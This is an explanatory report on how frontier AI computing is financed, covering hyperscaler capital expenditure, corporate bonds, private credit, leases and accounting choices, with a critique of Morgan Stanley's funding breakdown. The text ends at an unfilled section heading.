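# Estimating Who Funds Frontier AI Computing

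## The money behind AI computing and why its sources are counted

Developing and running AI models takes a very large amount of computing. The chips sit in data centers, large buildings with their own cooling and power connections, and companies have to pay for much of this before it earns them anything. An estimate of who funds AI computing divides that spending among its sources: company profits, bondholders, private lenders, shareholders, sovereign funds and governments. No public record shows this breakdown. Companies publish how much they spend and borrow, but seldom which loan paid for which building, so analysts combine the figures they can observe with assumptions about the rest.

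A handful of companies, known as hyperscalers, do most of the spending. They are the largest operators of cloud services and data centers, usually Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, and sometimes Oracle. Their spending on long-lived assets such as data centers, servers and chips is called capital expenditure, or capex. Without Oracle, they spent about $416 billion on capex in 2025, up from $251 billion in 2024, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, an annual review by the blogger Charles Fitzgerald. The 2025 figure comes from company accounts. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, added up the companies' plans for 2026 after their October results and got $720–740 billion, of which they had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September. The 2026 total is based on the companies' own forecasts, called guidance, and was a little over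 $640 billion in January. Other totals are higher or lower, depending on which companies and leases they include.

### From a saver's dollar to a chip

By a common rule of thumb, the building accounts for a quarter of the cost of a new data center and the equipment inside it for three quarters, according to *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. A hypothetical $40 billion campus would therefore need $10 billion for the building and $30 billion for chips and other equipment.

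A teacher pays a dollar into a pension fund, which places it with a private credit fund. The credit fund lends it to a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate company that exists only to own and borrow against one project or pool of assets. The SPV pays builders to construct a data center. A hyperscaler rents the finished building, fills it with $30 billion of equipment bought with its own cash, and sells the computing to a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The developer pays the hyperscaler, the hyperscaler pays rent to the SPV, and the SPV repays the credit fund with interest.

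Suppose the SPV raises its $10 billion as $8 billion of loans and $2 billion of equity, the owners' stake. The hyperscaler supplies a fifth of the equity, or $0.4 billion, and outside sponsors supply $1.6 billion. The hyperscaler also signs a fifteen-year lease at $1.2 billion a year and gives a residual value guarantee, a promise to cover up to $3 billion of the shortfall if the building is later worth less than an agreed amount. The BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) describes this as the common pattern, with sponsors' equity, privately placed debt, and a hyperscaler that has a minority stake, a long lease and perhaps some guarantees. The lenders rely on the hyperscaler's credit, but most of the debt stays off its balance sheet and the rent appears each year as an operating expense. The BIS calls this "shadow borrowing".

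According to Platformonomics, Meta owns 20% of the $27 billion data center project in Louisiana, has committed to pay for its use, and guarantees the other investors' returns if it does not renew the lease. According to Fitzgerald's October figures, this project and a similar one in Texas are expected to cost $41 billion in total. Meta has agreed to invest 20% of that, or $8.2 billion, which leaves $32.8 billion to come from others.

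Two other routes are shorter. In one, an advertiser pays Google, which keeps part of the payment as profit and uses it to buy chips for training its own Gemini models, so no outside investor is involved. In the other, a lender finances a specialist compute provider, a smaller company such as CoreWeave that mainly rents out AI chips, and takes the chips as collateral. Chip makers often guarantee the resale value of that collateral so that customers can borrow to buy from them, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese news account of the US Federal Reserve's November 2026 stability report.

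On any of these routes, who paid depends on how far back one traces the money. If a frontier developer pays its cloud bill with money from venture investors, the hyperscaler books the payment as revenue, and the chips it buys next appear to be funded from its own cash. Some suppliers also invest in their own customers. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) reports a review of 14 such circular deals since 2023, which exchanged about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue.

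### The sources, one by one

Operating cash flow is the cash a company's business generates in a period, before capital expenditure (capex). Free cash flow is what remains after subtracting capex, and it is the usual sign of whether a company can pay for its own construction. The first three columns below use Platformonomics' figures for 2025, and the last uses Fitzgerald's for 2026.

| $ billion | Operating cash flow, 2025 | Capex, 2025 | Difference | Capex planned for 2026 |
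|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 139.5 | 134.7 | 4.8 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 164.7 | 91.5 | 73.2 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115.8 | 72.2 | 43.6 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 160.5 | 118.0 | 42.5 | 170 |
| Total | 580.5 | 416.4 | 164.1 | 720–740 |

The difference somewhat understates free cash flow because the capex column includes equipment on finance leases (about $29 billion at Microsoft), which the companies pay for over its working life. Even on this measure, the four could cover their 2025 capex from their own business and have money left over. Their planned 2026 capex exceeds their entire 2025 operating cash flow by $140–160 billion, though the true gap is smaller because operating cash flow will have grown by then.

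Corporate debt is money that a company borrows in its own name, mostly by selling bonds. It has been the hyperscalers' main source of outside finance, according to the BIS, and they sold more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025, most with terms of over five years. The Bank of England expects their AI-related bond sales to more than double in 2026, to over $305 billion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

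Private credit means loans that a borrower negotiates directly with a non-bank lender and that do not trade publicly. Aldasoro and colleagues found that such loans to AI companies had grown from almost nothing to more than $200 billion, nearly 8% of all private credit. This total should be read with care because it covers every borrower that the data company PitchBook files under artificial intelligence, big data or cloud technology, and because the average loan was $169 million, far smaller than the debt behind a $27 billion campus.

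An asset-backed security is tradable debt repaid from a pool of assets. The owner of several finished data centers can move the leases into a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), which sells securities to investors and pays them out of the tenants' rent.

Equity is money that a company receives in exchange for a share of ownership and does not have to repay. Venture investors buy shares in private companies, including the younger frontier developers. Public equity is shares that trade on a stock exchange. In June 2026 Alphabet priced an $84.75 billion share sale, the largest ever by a listed company, according to the financial data firm FactSet (2026). Of that, $44.75 billion was for general purposes such as AI capex. The other $40 billion, almost half the total, was mainly to cover taxes on employees' share awards, so counting the whole sale as AI funding would overstate the amount raised for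 AI.

Sovereign funds are investment funds that belong to a state, such as those of Norway and Abu Dhabi. State funding comes from the public budget, as grants, tax relief or cheap loans. Aldasoro and colleagues attribute part of the rise in spending on American chip factories to the US CHIPS and Science Act, which supports the production of chips rather than the data centers that use them.

These categories mix forms of financing with types of investor, so they can overlap. Private credit is a form of lending, while a sovereign fund is an investor that can put money into a private credit fund. Look-through means tracing money past a fund or vehicle to the investors who ultimately supplied it. An analyst who skips this step may report the private credit fund as the source and miss the state that supplied the money.

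Funding is also hard to trace within a single company, because money from different sources is pooled. If Amazon sells bonds in a year when its operating cash flow would just cover its capex, one analyst can say that the cash paid for the servers, while another can say that the bonds paid for some of them and freed cash for other uses. Analysts settle this with an attribution rule, an assumption about which of a company's sources of money paid for which of its uses. Where even a rule gives no answer, they use a residual estimate, which they calculate by subtracting known amounts from a total. Any error in the total or the subtracted amounts carries over into the estimate.

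### The turn to outside money since 2024

Until recently, it was easy to say who funded AI computing, because the hyperscalers paid for nearly all of it themselves. FactSet found that the yearly increase in debt at the five hyperscalers, including Oracle, rose from 9% of their capex in fiscal 2024 to 32% in the twelve months to mid-2026. On capex of about $490 billion, that is some $157 billion of added debt. Lenders did not necessarily pay for 32% of the data centers, because these companies also buy back shares and have other expenses. Estimating the lenders' share requires a rule for attributing the debt to particular spending.

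Other measures show the same trend. By Fitzgerald's figures, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft had a combined free cash flow of $62 billion in the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, free cash flow was negative at all of them except Microsoft. Across all borrowers, new debt tied to advanced computing was $130 billion in 2023 and had passed $680 billion in 2026 by October, according to Federal Reserve figures reported in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

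Borrowing is attractive for assets like data centers because it spreads the cost over the years in which they bring in revenue. Aldasoro and colleagues made that argument in January 2026 and thought new share sales might be neither timely nor cheap. Alphabet's record share sale came five months later. The mix of funding sources is changing so fast that one year's percentages are a poor guide to the next year's.

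### Who wants the shares, and for what

Financial-stability authorities, chiefly central banks and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), want to know who would lose money if AI earned less than its backers expect, so they count commitments as well as spending. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve gave data-center borrowing its own section in its stability report, which none of the previous five editions had. Lichtenberg reports that the Fed counted more than $1 trillion in leases that seven large technology companies had signed but not yet begun. It found over $2 trillion more in residual value guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, under which a buyer pays whether or not it uses what it ordered. It named high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lending vehicles among the holders of the riskier debt. The Bank of England added such commitments to the debt that hyperscalers have already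 issued and got a total of slightly more than $4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026).

Totals like these suit their purpose, but they are close to useless for working out who is paying for chips. On the invented campus, the hyperscaler has promised $18 billion in rent and up to $3 billion under its guarantee, or up to $21 billion in obligations on a building that cost $10 billion. Most of the payments fall due far in the future, so discounted at 7% a year they are worth about $12 billion today. The Federal Reserve notes that its figures are undiscounted and "not directly comparable" with debt.

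Investors want to know how much new debt and equity will be offered for sale, in what form, and whether the borrower can service the debt. They count the campus as $8 billion of new private credit. Their estimates are forecasts, often of a gap. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reported a $600 billion gap projected by a London equity research firm.

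Market shares also depend on which borrowers are counted and which total they are compared with. The Bank of England put hyperscalers' AI bonds at about 8% of global investment-grade issuance in 2026, while the Federal Reserve put advanced computing at about 31%. Both figures can be right because the Federal Reserve counted a wider group of borrowers and left financial companies out of the total, which excludes the many bonds that banks issue.

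The third audience asks whether credit conditions or financial rules could slow frontier AI. The IMF warned in April 2026 that AI investment could slow significantly if the war in the Middle East continued. In October, Vamvakidis and Wu called on the IMF's blog for limits on borrowing in AI and private credit, including capital and concentration requirements on banks' exposures. They wanted to keep the financial system stable, but such requirements could also make bank financing for data centers more expensive or harder to get.

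This audience needs a much narrower number, one that isolates frontier training compute. This is the computing used to develop the most capable models, including experiments, but not to serve users. If the developer on the invented campus uses 40% of the capacity this way, training accounts for $16 billion of the $40 billion, and its proportional share of the SPV's loans is $3.2 billion. The next step is to assess regulatory reach, which is how far an existing financial regulator could limit, price or at least see that $3.2 billion.

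Even an exact figure would not show what would happen if lenders stopped making these loans. Alphabet or Microsoft could probably pay for such a building with cash or ordinary bonds, though they would have less money for other uses. Oracle would find this much harder. FactSet attributes Oracle's high and growing debt to its contracts to build capacity for OpenAI, and in July 2026 the rating agency S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to one notch above speculative grade. Private lenders could therefore be critical to one frontier developer even if they supplied only a small part of all AI spending.

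## Deciding which spending to count

A claim that lenders pay for 30% of AI infrastructure depends on the total spending it is measured against, so an analyst has to choose that total before looking for any loans. Published totals range from a few hundred billion dollars to more than $7 trillion. They cover different companies, places and years, so two analysts can agree on every loan and still report different shares.

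Apart from Platformonomics' $416 billion for 2025, the best-known totals are forecasts. Morgan Stanley's *Bridging a $1.5tr Data Center Financing Gap* (Patkar, Tyler and colleagues, 2025) forecasts $2.9 trillion of data-center spending from 2025 to 2028. Goldman Sachs forecasts $5.3 trillion for the largest technology companies in *Private Markets Are Expected to Have a Growing Role* (2026) and $7.6 trillion for the whole industry in *Tracking Trillions* (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026). McKinsey's *The cost of compute* (April 2025) forecasts $6.7 trillion, often rounded to "nearly $7 trillion".

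| Total | Years | Average per year | Whose spending | AI only? | Power supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platformonomics, $416 billion | 2025 | $0.42 trillion | Four companies | No | Only what they buy themselves |
| Morgan Stanley, $2.9 trillion | 2025–28 | $0.7 trillion | All data centers | No; about $2.5 trillion is AI | Left out |
| Goldman Sachs, $5.3 trillion | 2025–30 | $0.9 trillion | Four companies | No | Only what they buy themselves |
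| McKinsey, $6.7 trillion | 2025–30 | $1.1–1.3 trillion | All data centers | No; $5.2 trillion is AI | Included |
| Lee and Greenbaum, $7.6 trillion | 2026–31 | $1.3 trillion | All AI data centers | Yes | Included |

### Companies, countries and kinds of data center

Analysts disagree about which companies count as hyperscalers. Platformonomics counts four and complains that Morgan Stanley has counted 11 and another research firm 21. Voronoi's *Big Tech AI Spending Over Time* adds Oracle as a fifth and puts their combined 2025 capex at $448 billion. GII Research's *Hyperscale Market Tracker, 4Q25* gives an annualized $507 billion for a still wider group.

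Counting only the five largest hyperscalers makes AI computing look more self-funded than it is, because other companies pay for their chips differently. Epoch AI, a research organization, estimates that the five owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Specialist compute providers own some of the rest, and they had borrowed about $35 billion directly against chips and other assets, according to Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*. A five-company total leaves out both that debt and the chips it bought.

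The next choice is which countries' spending to count. Company accounts cover spending worldwide, while official statistics cover only domestic spending. An analyst who divides the hyperscalers' worldwide borrowing by a US total will therefore overstate the share of debt. Patkar and colleagues placed about $1.7 trillion of their $2.9 trillion in the United States. McKinsey's *The data center dividend* projects that the American share of its total will be more than 40%. Aldasoro and colleagues covered only the United States in their BIS bulletin because few other countries publish enough detail. Even the official US figures included only construction spending on data centers, and they estimated equipment spending at three times that amount.

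An estimate also depends on which data centers count as AI. Patkar and colleagues modelled AI and ordinary computing separately and put ordinary computing at 18% of spending in 2025, falling to 14% in 2028. It makes up 22% of McKinsey's total. The hyperscalers do not publish the AI part of their capex, though Amazon comes closest. According to Platformonomics, its cloud division accounted for $96.5 billion of its $134.7 billion of capex in 2025. Totals of "AI spending" often include the other $38 billion, which went to things like warehouses, trucks and satellites. Even the cloud division's figure mixes AI with ordinary web hosting.

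Economic statistics can make the total much larger. In the bulletin by Aldasoro and colleagues, US spending on data centers and chip factories was about 1% of GDP in mid-2025, while all investment in information technology, including software, was 5%. An analyst has to apply the same boundary to borrowing as to spending. Anyone who removes warehouses from the total should also remove the bonds that paid for them, but no published figure shows which bonds those were.

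### Power, and the number of years

Most data-center totals include the cooling and electrical equipment on the site, but only some include the power stations and transmission lines beyond it. Patkar and colleagues left these out and thought they would cost at least another $300 billion. McKinsey includes them, with about $0.4 trillion for generation. That is only 6% of its total, so power accounts for little of the gap between McKinsey's total and Morgan Stanley's. Including power can still change the mix of funders, because utilities pay for much of this equipment with money they raise themselves.

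The number of years counted explains much more. Patkar and colleagues expected annual spending to rise from $493 billion in 2025 to $920 billion in 2028, so 2028 counts almost twice as much as 2025 in their four-year total. If companies borrow more as they build more, the debt share over four years will be higher than the share in 2025. Lee and Greenbaum give AI chips a useful life of four to six years, so a six-year total can include both the original chips and the ones that replace them. They found that small changes in this assumption moved the cumulative total by hundreds of billions of dollars.

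Goldman's totals of $5.3 trillion and $7.6 trillion cover different periods and have different origins, so the difference between them is not a meaningful estimate. The smaller total covers fiscal years 2025 to 2030 and only Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, according to Reuters' *Private infra, real estate capital to play larger financing role* (2026). Lee and Greenbaum's larger total runs from 2026 to 2031. They started from Wall Street forecasts of the chip maker Nvidia's sales, assumed that Nvidia gets 75% of all spending on AI computing, and worked out the buildings and power that so many chips would need. They call the result a scenario, not a forecast. investingLive's *AI infrastructure spend on track to rival world's largest economies, Goldman says* (2026) presented both totals as covering the same five years, which could lead a reader to subtract them and wrongly conclude that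 companies outside the big four will spend $2.3 trillion.

Forecasts also go out of date quickly. In July 2025, Patkar and colleagues used an estimate of almost $1.6 trillion for hyperscaler capex over the four years to 2028. If current plans hold, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft alone will have spent more than 70% of that by the end of 2026, in half the time. Goldman raised its own forecast from $4.5 trillion to $5.3 trillion after one round of quarterly results. This is the main reason Goldman's total for four companies can exceed Morgan Stanley's total for the whole world.

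### Paid, received or promised

A company can count a server when it signs the order, when the server arrives, or when it pays the bill. In the quarter to June 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported capex of $41 billion but cash payments of $35.8 billion. The difference reflects $5.6 billion of new finance leases, which involve no payment up front, and the lag between delivery and payment. The lag had little effect that quarter, but its effect can be large. In the second half of 2025, according to Epoch AI, the equipment that Microsoft had received but not yet paid for grew by about $16 billion, so its suppliers were in effect lending it that money.

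Commitments to future spending are larger still. As of June 2026, Microsoft alone had signed $329.1 billion of data-center leases that had not yet begun, according to The Standard's *Microsoft cloud forecast beats estimates*. Morgan Stanley's model assigns the whole cost of a data center to the year it opens, although the builders will have spent much of the money earlier.

Leases complicate the count. A finance lease amounts to buying an asset on credit, while an operating lease is closer to ordinary renting. US accounting rules classify a lease as a finance lease if it meets any of several tests. One is whether it covers the major part of the asset's remaining life, which companies commonly take to mean at least 75%. Another is whether the payments, discounted to today's value, come to nearly all of the asset's value, commonly at least 90%. Both kinds of lease appear on the balance sheet.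 The lease note in Microsoft's 2025 *Financial Statements and Supplementary Data* reports $44 billion of finance-lease assets under property and equipment, and lists $24.8 billion of operating-lease assets separately.

The two count very differently toward capex, and companies do not agree on how to count finance leases. According to Epoch AI, Microsoft adds new finance leases and deliveries it has not yet paid for to the cash it spends. Meta instead adds the principal it repays each year on its finance leases. Alphabet and Oracle count only cash. Epoch used the companies' filings to build a common measure, which is cash purchases plus new finance leases. It leaves out operating leases, so Epoch says it understates the companies' total investment.

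### Why five companies seem to spend less than four

Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, put the 2025 capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft at about $410 billion. Chicago Booth gives about $380 billion for those four companies plus Oracle. The second total is smaller even though it includes an extra company, so the two figures must measure different things.

Microsoft's finance leases don't seem to explain the discrepancy. Platformonomics includes $29 billion of them, and without them its total for four companies falls from $416 billion to $387 billion. Oracle should add roughly $32 billion, the gap between the totals from Voronoi and Platformonomics, which would bring the total for all five companies to about $420 billion.

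Differences between financial and calendar years explain the rest. Microsoft's financial year ends in June and Oracle's in May, so their "fiscal 2025" leaves out the second half of 2025. In those six months, by Epoch's count, Microsoft acquired $68 billion of physical assets, nearly as much as in the whole year before. The table below reconstructs both totals. Amazon's figure is the $131.8 billion reported by CoStar, a property data company, and those for Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft's calendar year come from Platformonomics. The fiscal-year figures for Microsoft and Oracle are the cash purchases in their annual reports.

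| $ billion | Calendar 2025, with Microsoft's finance leases | Fiscal 2025, without them |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 131.8 | 131.8 |
| Alphabet | 91.5 | 91.5 |
| Meta | 72.2 | 72.2 |
| Microsoft | 118.0 | 64.6 |
| Four companies | 413.5 | 360.1 |
| Oracle | not counted | 21.2 |
| Total | 413.5 | 381.3 |

Both results are within $4 billion of the published figures. The four-company subtotal in the second column also matches investingLive's $360 billion for 2025. Neither investingLive nor Chicago Booth explains how it calculated its number, so the method is an inference, but three matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. Microsoft accounts for the whole discrepancy. Its figure drops by $53 billion, about $29 billion from leases and the rest from timing, and Oracle then adds back $21 billion.

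The choice of which spending to count also affects growth rates. investingLive reported that the four companies' capex would more than double in 2026, from $360 billion to as much as $725 billion. The increase to $725 billion is 77% if measured from $410 billion. The lower rate is fairer because Microsoft's 2026 plan covers the calendar year and includes finance leases.

### How Microsoft's capex fell by $15 billion on paper

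In July 2026 Microsoft told investors that it was raising the expected life of its data centers and office buildings from 15 years to 25, effective that month. A longer life spreads a building's cost over more years, but Microsoft expected this to add very little to its profit for the year. Reported capex changed much more, because a building's expected life helps determine how its lease is classified.

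A company might rent a $10 billion data center for 15 years at $0.9 billion a year. At a discount rate of 7%, the rent is worth $8.2 billion today, or 82% of the building's value, which is under the 90% line. If the building has a life of 15 years, the lease covers all of that life and is therefore a finance lease. A company that counts capex as Microsoft does would add about $8.2 billion to it when the lease begins. If the company rents the same building on the same terms but the building has a life of 25 years, the lease covers 60% of that life and is an operating lease. It adds nothing to capex, and the rent appears each year as an operating expense.

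Microsoft had expected capex of about $190 billion for calendar 2026, according to the investment newsletter techstock01 in *Microsoft*. It lowered the figure to about $175 billion and said its expectations were otherwise unchanged. The new lifetimes applied only from July, so the entire $15 billion reduction falls within six months, and the effect on 2027 could be larger.

The new lifetimes distort an estimate of who pays because they leave the landlord's money out of capex. If Microsoft had covered everything except those $15 billion of leases with its own cash, cash would have funded 92% of capex under the old lifetimes and 100% under the new ones, although nobody's payments had changed. The four companies' plans for 2026, at $720–740 billion, also include Microsoft's figure on the new basis, so adding back $15 billion would make them more comparable with 2025.

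The change makes Microsoft's capex look lower, but it does not make its free cash flow look higher. 董 (2026), in *AI“资本局*, a Chinese news account of a Morgan Stanley report, says it does both. In the June quarter, Microsoft subtracted $35.8 billion of cash payments from $55.4 billion of operating cash flow and reported free cash flow of $19.6 billion. Those payments did not include finance leases, so removing the leases from capex cannot raise free cash flow. Over time the change may even lower free cash flow a little, because all the rent on an operating lease comes out of operating cash flow, while only the interest on a finance lease does.

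Epoch's common measure will also fall when leases move from one category to the other. For a series that spans July 2026, an analyst can either use cash purchases alone, which the change does not affect, or add new operating leases for every year. Adding the leases captures more of the construction, but it can count a data center twice if the landlord is already in the total as a developer.

Delays in leased buildings can also look like spending cuts, because a finance lease counts toward capex only when it begins. Microsoft had forecast more than $50 billion of capex for the September quarter, a figure that already reflected the new lifetimes. It reported $45.2 billion and disclosed delays in capacity it expected from other companies, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026).

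### One year's borrowing and all the debt still owed

Capex is a flow, the amount spent over a period, while debt outstanding is a stock, the amount borrowers owe on a given day, including on loans from earlier years. Chicago Booth reports that the hyperscalers issued about $120 billion of bonds in 2025 and puts their outstanding bonds at about $520 billion. Dividing the $520 billion by the five companies' 2025 capex of $448 billion gives 116%, which is not the share of that capex funded by debt.

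Other cases of the same mistake look reasonable. According to Aldasoro and colleagues, AI companies had $200 billion or more of private credit outstanding, of which funds had lent just over $40 billion in 2025. The stock of $200 billion is 41% of Morgan Stanley's figure for worldwide spending that year, $493 billion, while the flow of $40 billion is 8%. The 8% is the appropriate share because it compares one year's lending with the same year's spending. Even a flow can mislead, because companies use some of the money from new bonds to repay old ones.

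With the hyperscalers' $120 billion of new bonds, the choice of total works out as follows:

- Against Chicago Booth's $380 billion of capex for the five companies, the bonds equal 32%.
- Against Morgan Stanley's $493 billion for all the world's data centers, the same bonds equal 24%.

The first figure compares the five companies' bond sales with their own capex, including warehouses. The second compares those sales with worldwide spending on data centers, so other companies' debt would have to be added. Replacing the $380 billion with Voronoi's $448 billion for the same five companies lowers the first figure from 32% to 27%. Converting any of these percentages into a share of funding still requires an attribution rule. For frontier AI, the worldwide total is the better starting point, even though it is a modelled estimate, because frontier developers also rent chips from companies outside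 the five.

### A checklist for the total

- **Companies:** name them, and take the borrowing from the same group.
- **Place:** match worldwide debt with worldwide spending.
- **Purpose:** say whether ordinary cloud computing and warehouses are in, and who estimated the AI part.
- **Power:** say whether power stations and grid connections are in.
- **Period:** give the months as well as the year, and the date of any forecast.
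- **Timing:** choose cash paid, goods received or contracts signed, and treat both kinds of lease the same way in every year.
- **Flow or stock:** divide one year's new money by one year's spending.

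## Published breakdowns and how they were made

Most of what banks publish about AI funding covers one channel, such as bonds, or estimates how much outside money the industry will need. Breakdowns that cover every kind of funder are rarer. The most quoted one is by Patkar and colleagues at the investment bank Morgan Stanley, who published it in July 2025 and split their $2.9 trillion forecast for 2025–28 into five parts.

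| Source of money | Amount | Share | How they arrived at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' cash | $1.4 trillion | 48% | Forecast capex minus bonds |
| Corporate bonds | $200 billion | 7% | Judgment, checked against the bond market |
| Securitized debt | $150 billion | 5% | Model of US data centers |
| Private credit | $800 billion | 28% | 70% of what was left |
| Other capital | $350 billion | 12% | 30% of what was left |

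Securitized debt here means asset-backed securities and similar bonds backed by mortgages on the buildings. Other capital covers private equity, venture capital, government funding and bank loans.

### The cash figure

The calculation starts with the hyperscalers' capex, which Morgan Stanley's equity analysts expected to total almost $1.6 trillion over the four years. Patkar and colleagues subtracted $200 billion for bonds and treated the remaining $1.4 trillion as cash. Their chart labels this number "Proxy / Plug", where a plug is a figure an analyst enters to make a sum add up.

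The cash figure is lower than what the companies could afford on the same equity analysts' forecasts. The analysts expected operating cash flow of almost $3 trillion, roughly enough to pay for every data center in the forecast. After capex and about $550 billion of dividends and share buybacks, the companies would still have had about $700 billion. Patkar and colleagues assumed that the companies would save this money or spend it on other things, such as acquisitions. If all of it had gone into data centers, cash would have covered 72% of the total. The $1.5 trillion "financing gap" in the report's title depends heavily on what a few companies choose to do with spare cash.

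By contrast, a mismatch in scope makes the estimated cash share too high. The $1.6 trillion is all of the hyperscalers' capex, including Amazon's warehouses, while the $2.9 trillion covers only data centers. Patkar and colleagues acknowledged this and called their analysis "basic".

### Bonds and securitized debt

The $200 billion for bonds is well below what the companies could have borrowed. Patkar and colleagues found that Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon alone could borrow more than $500 billion before reaching the debt levels at which the rating agency S&P might downgrade them. They also tried a stricter limit, capping each company at $85 billion of bonds in the main US index, about as much as AT&T or Comcast had, which left room for about $150 billion. They calculated that $200 billion of new bonds would raise the technology sector's share of the index from 9.6% to about 12%, which they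 considered manageable.

They chose $200 billion for bonds because they expected companies to be reluctant to borrow heavily while the returns on AI were uncertain. Patkar repeated the point in Morgan Stanley's *How Credit Markets Could Finance AI’s Trillion Dollar Gap* (2025), a podcast about the report, and put the four largest hyperscalers' capacity to borrow at over $600 billion. The bond figure is therefore a guess about how much companies would be willing to borrow, and the report calls it a "plug" as well.

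Patkar and colleagues modeled only the $150 billion of securitized debt separately. Data-center owners sold about $53 billion of such debt between 2018 and mid-2025, backed by about 4 gigawatts of US capacity, or just under 10% of the country's total. Analysts measure data centers by the electric power they can draw, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Patkar and colleagues assumed that owners would securitize up to 25% of new US capacity by 2028. They expected 21 gigawatts of new capacity in 2028, so about 5 gigawatts would back $62 billion of debt. That is roughly $12 billion per gigawatt, close to the $13 billion on existing deals.

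This figure is easier to check than the others, but it doesn't measure new construction funding. Owners often use the proceeds to repay the construction loan on a finished building, which can move the building from the private credit row to the securitized row without any new spending on it.

### Dividing what was left

Taking cash, bonds and securitized debt away from $2.9 trillion leaves $1.15 trillion. Patkar and colleagues gave 70% of this remainder, or $805 billion, to private credit and 30%, or $345 billion, to other capital, and then rounded both. Written out, the method has a property that is easy to miss:

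- Cash = hyperscaler capex − bonds
- Remainder = total − cash − bonds − securitized debt
- Substituting the first line into the second: remainder = total − hyperscaler capex − securitized debt = $2.9 trillion − $1.6 trillion − $0.15 trillion = $1.15 trillion

The bond figure does not affect the private credit estimate, which depends on the total, the hyperscalers' capex, securitized debt and the 70/30 ratio. Assuming $600 billion of bonds would have lowered cash to $1 trillion, or 34% of the total, and left private credit at $800 billion. With the total unchanged, every extra $100 billion of hyperscaler capex lowers private credit by $70 billion.

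Their case for the ratio rested partly on market conditions. Private equity funds were having trouble selling older investments, few companies were going public, and Morgan Stanley's economists expected seven interest-rate cuts in 2026, which would make debt cheaper. The rest of the case came from comparable loans and projects:

- Data-center loans and commercial mortgages often cover 70–80% of a property's value.
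- In Abilene, Texas, the first site of OpenAI's Stargate data-center program, construction loans supplied just over $9 billion of a $15 billion project, or about 63%.
- The AI Infrastructure Partnership, formed by BlackRock, Microsoft and others, planned to raise $30 billion of equity and invest up to $100 billion including debt, which makes 70% debt.
- Stargate as a whole planned on 10–20% equity, and so on 80–90% debt.

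Applying these ratios to the $1.15 trillion gives from about $720 billion to $1.04 trillion of debt, or 25–36% of all spending. The authors' 70% is toward the lower end of these ratios.

A more serious problem is that these ratios compare debt with equity, whoever the lender is. Patkar and colleagues used the 70% for private credit alone and put bank loans into the other 30%. Yet a bank, J.P. Morgan, originated two construction loans totaling $9.6 billion for the Abilene campus and was the sole underwriter of both. It may have passed some of the debt on to other lenders, but the deal is weak evidence for private credit's share. It would be safer to read the $800 billion as loans from banks and private lenders together.

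The remainder also includes spending on every data center that the hyperscalers do not pay for themselves. If a Chinese internet company or a European bank builds one out of its own profits, that money fits none of the five categories, but the ratio still counts 70% of it as private credit.

### The authors' caveats and their employer's interests

Patkar and colleagues warned that their projections involved "considerable assumptions and admittedly some guesswork". They found state spending especially hard to estimate, partly because the other rows may already include money from sovereign funds. They acknowledged leases as another form of financing but gave them no row. On the Morgan Stanley podcast, Patkar again called the $350 billion a "plug" and said the split could be off, because companies would probably sell more bonds if AI revenue grew faster than expected and would need more outside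 money of other kinds if it grew more slowly.

Morgan Stanley discloses in the report that it does business, and seeks to do business, with the companies it covers, and that it may trade their debt. Its analysts' pay depends partly on the firm's revenues, including those from investment banking, though not on particular deals. Banks also earn fees for arranging bonds and securitizations, so Morgan Stanley stands to gain if clients believe there is a $1.5 trillion gap to fill. The report also points investors to asset managers and banks that could profit from the growth of private credit. These are good reasons to look for independent figures, but they don't show that the bank inflated this one. Underwriting bonds is a core part of its business, but its analysts set the bond figure far below their own estimates of what companies could borrow.

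### How the split spread

Other authors have reused the split in ways that make it look more certain. Van Nieuwerburgh (Columbia Business School, 2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, restated it as about 60% equity and 40% debt. Those percentages require counting both company cash and all other capital as equity, even though other capital includes bank loans. The debt comes to $1.15 trillion, which by coincidence equals the remainder that Morgan Stanley divided.

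Van Nieuwerburgh also pointed out that the 40% obscures a difference between equipment and buildings. Hyperscalers mostly use their cash to buy equipment, while outside lenders mostly finance buildings and power, so debt probably covers 70–80% of the cost of the buildings. The Morgan Stanley figures are consistent with this, since all the private credit and securitized debt, $950 billion, would cover 73% of the cost of the $1.3 trillion of buildings in the forecast if it all went to them. However, this is not independent support, because most of the $950 billion was derived from the 70/30 assumption. Hyperscalers and outside lenders also don't divide the spending this strictly, since hyperscalers typically build 20–45% of the capacity they need themselves, according to an Apollo estimate that Patkar and colleagues cite.

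The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Financing the Data Center Boom* (2026) still quoted the $1.5 trillion gap. Morgan Stanley's *AI's $3 Trillion Question* (2026), a panel recorded in March, roughly repeated it. The credit analyst Lindsay Tyler said on the panel that cash could fund about half of the spending, with private credit leading the rest. Tyler listed newer funding channels, including high-yield bonds for construction and loans backed by chips or computing contracts, but gave no new percentages.

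### Hepp's map of outstanding debt

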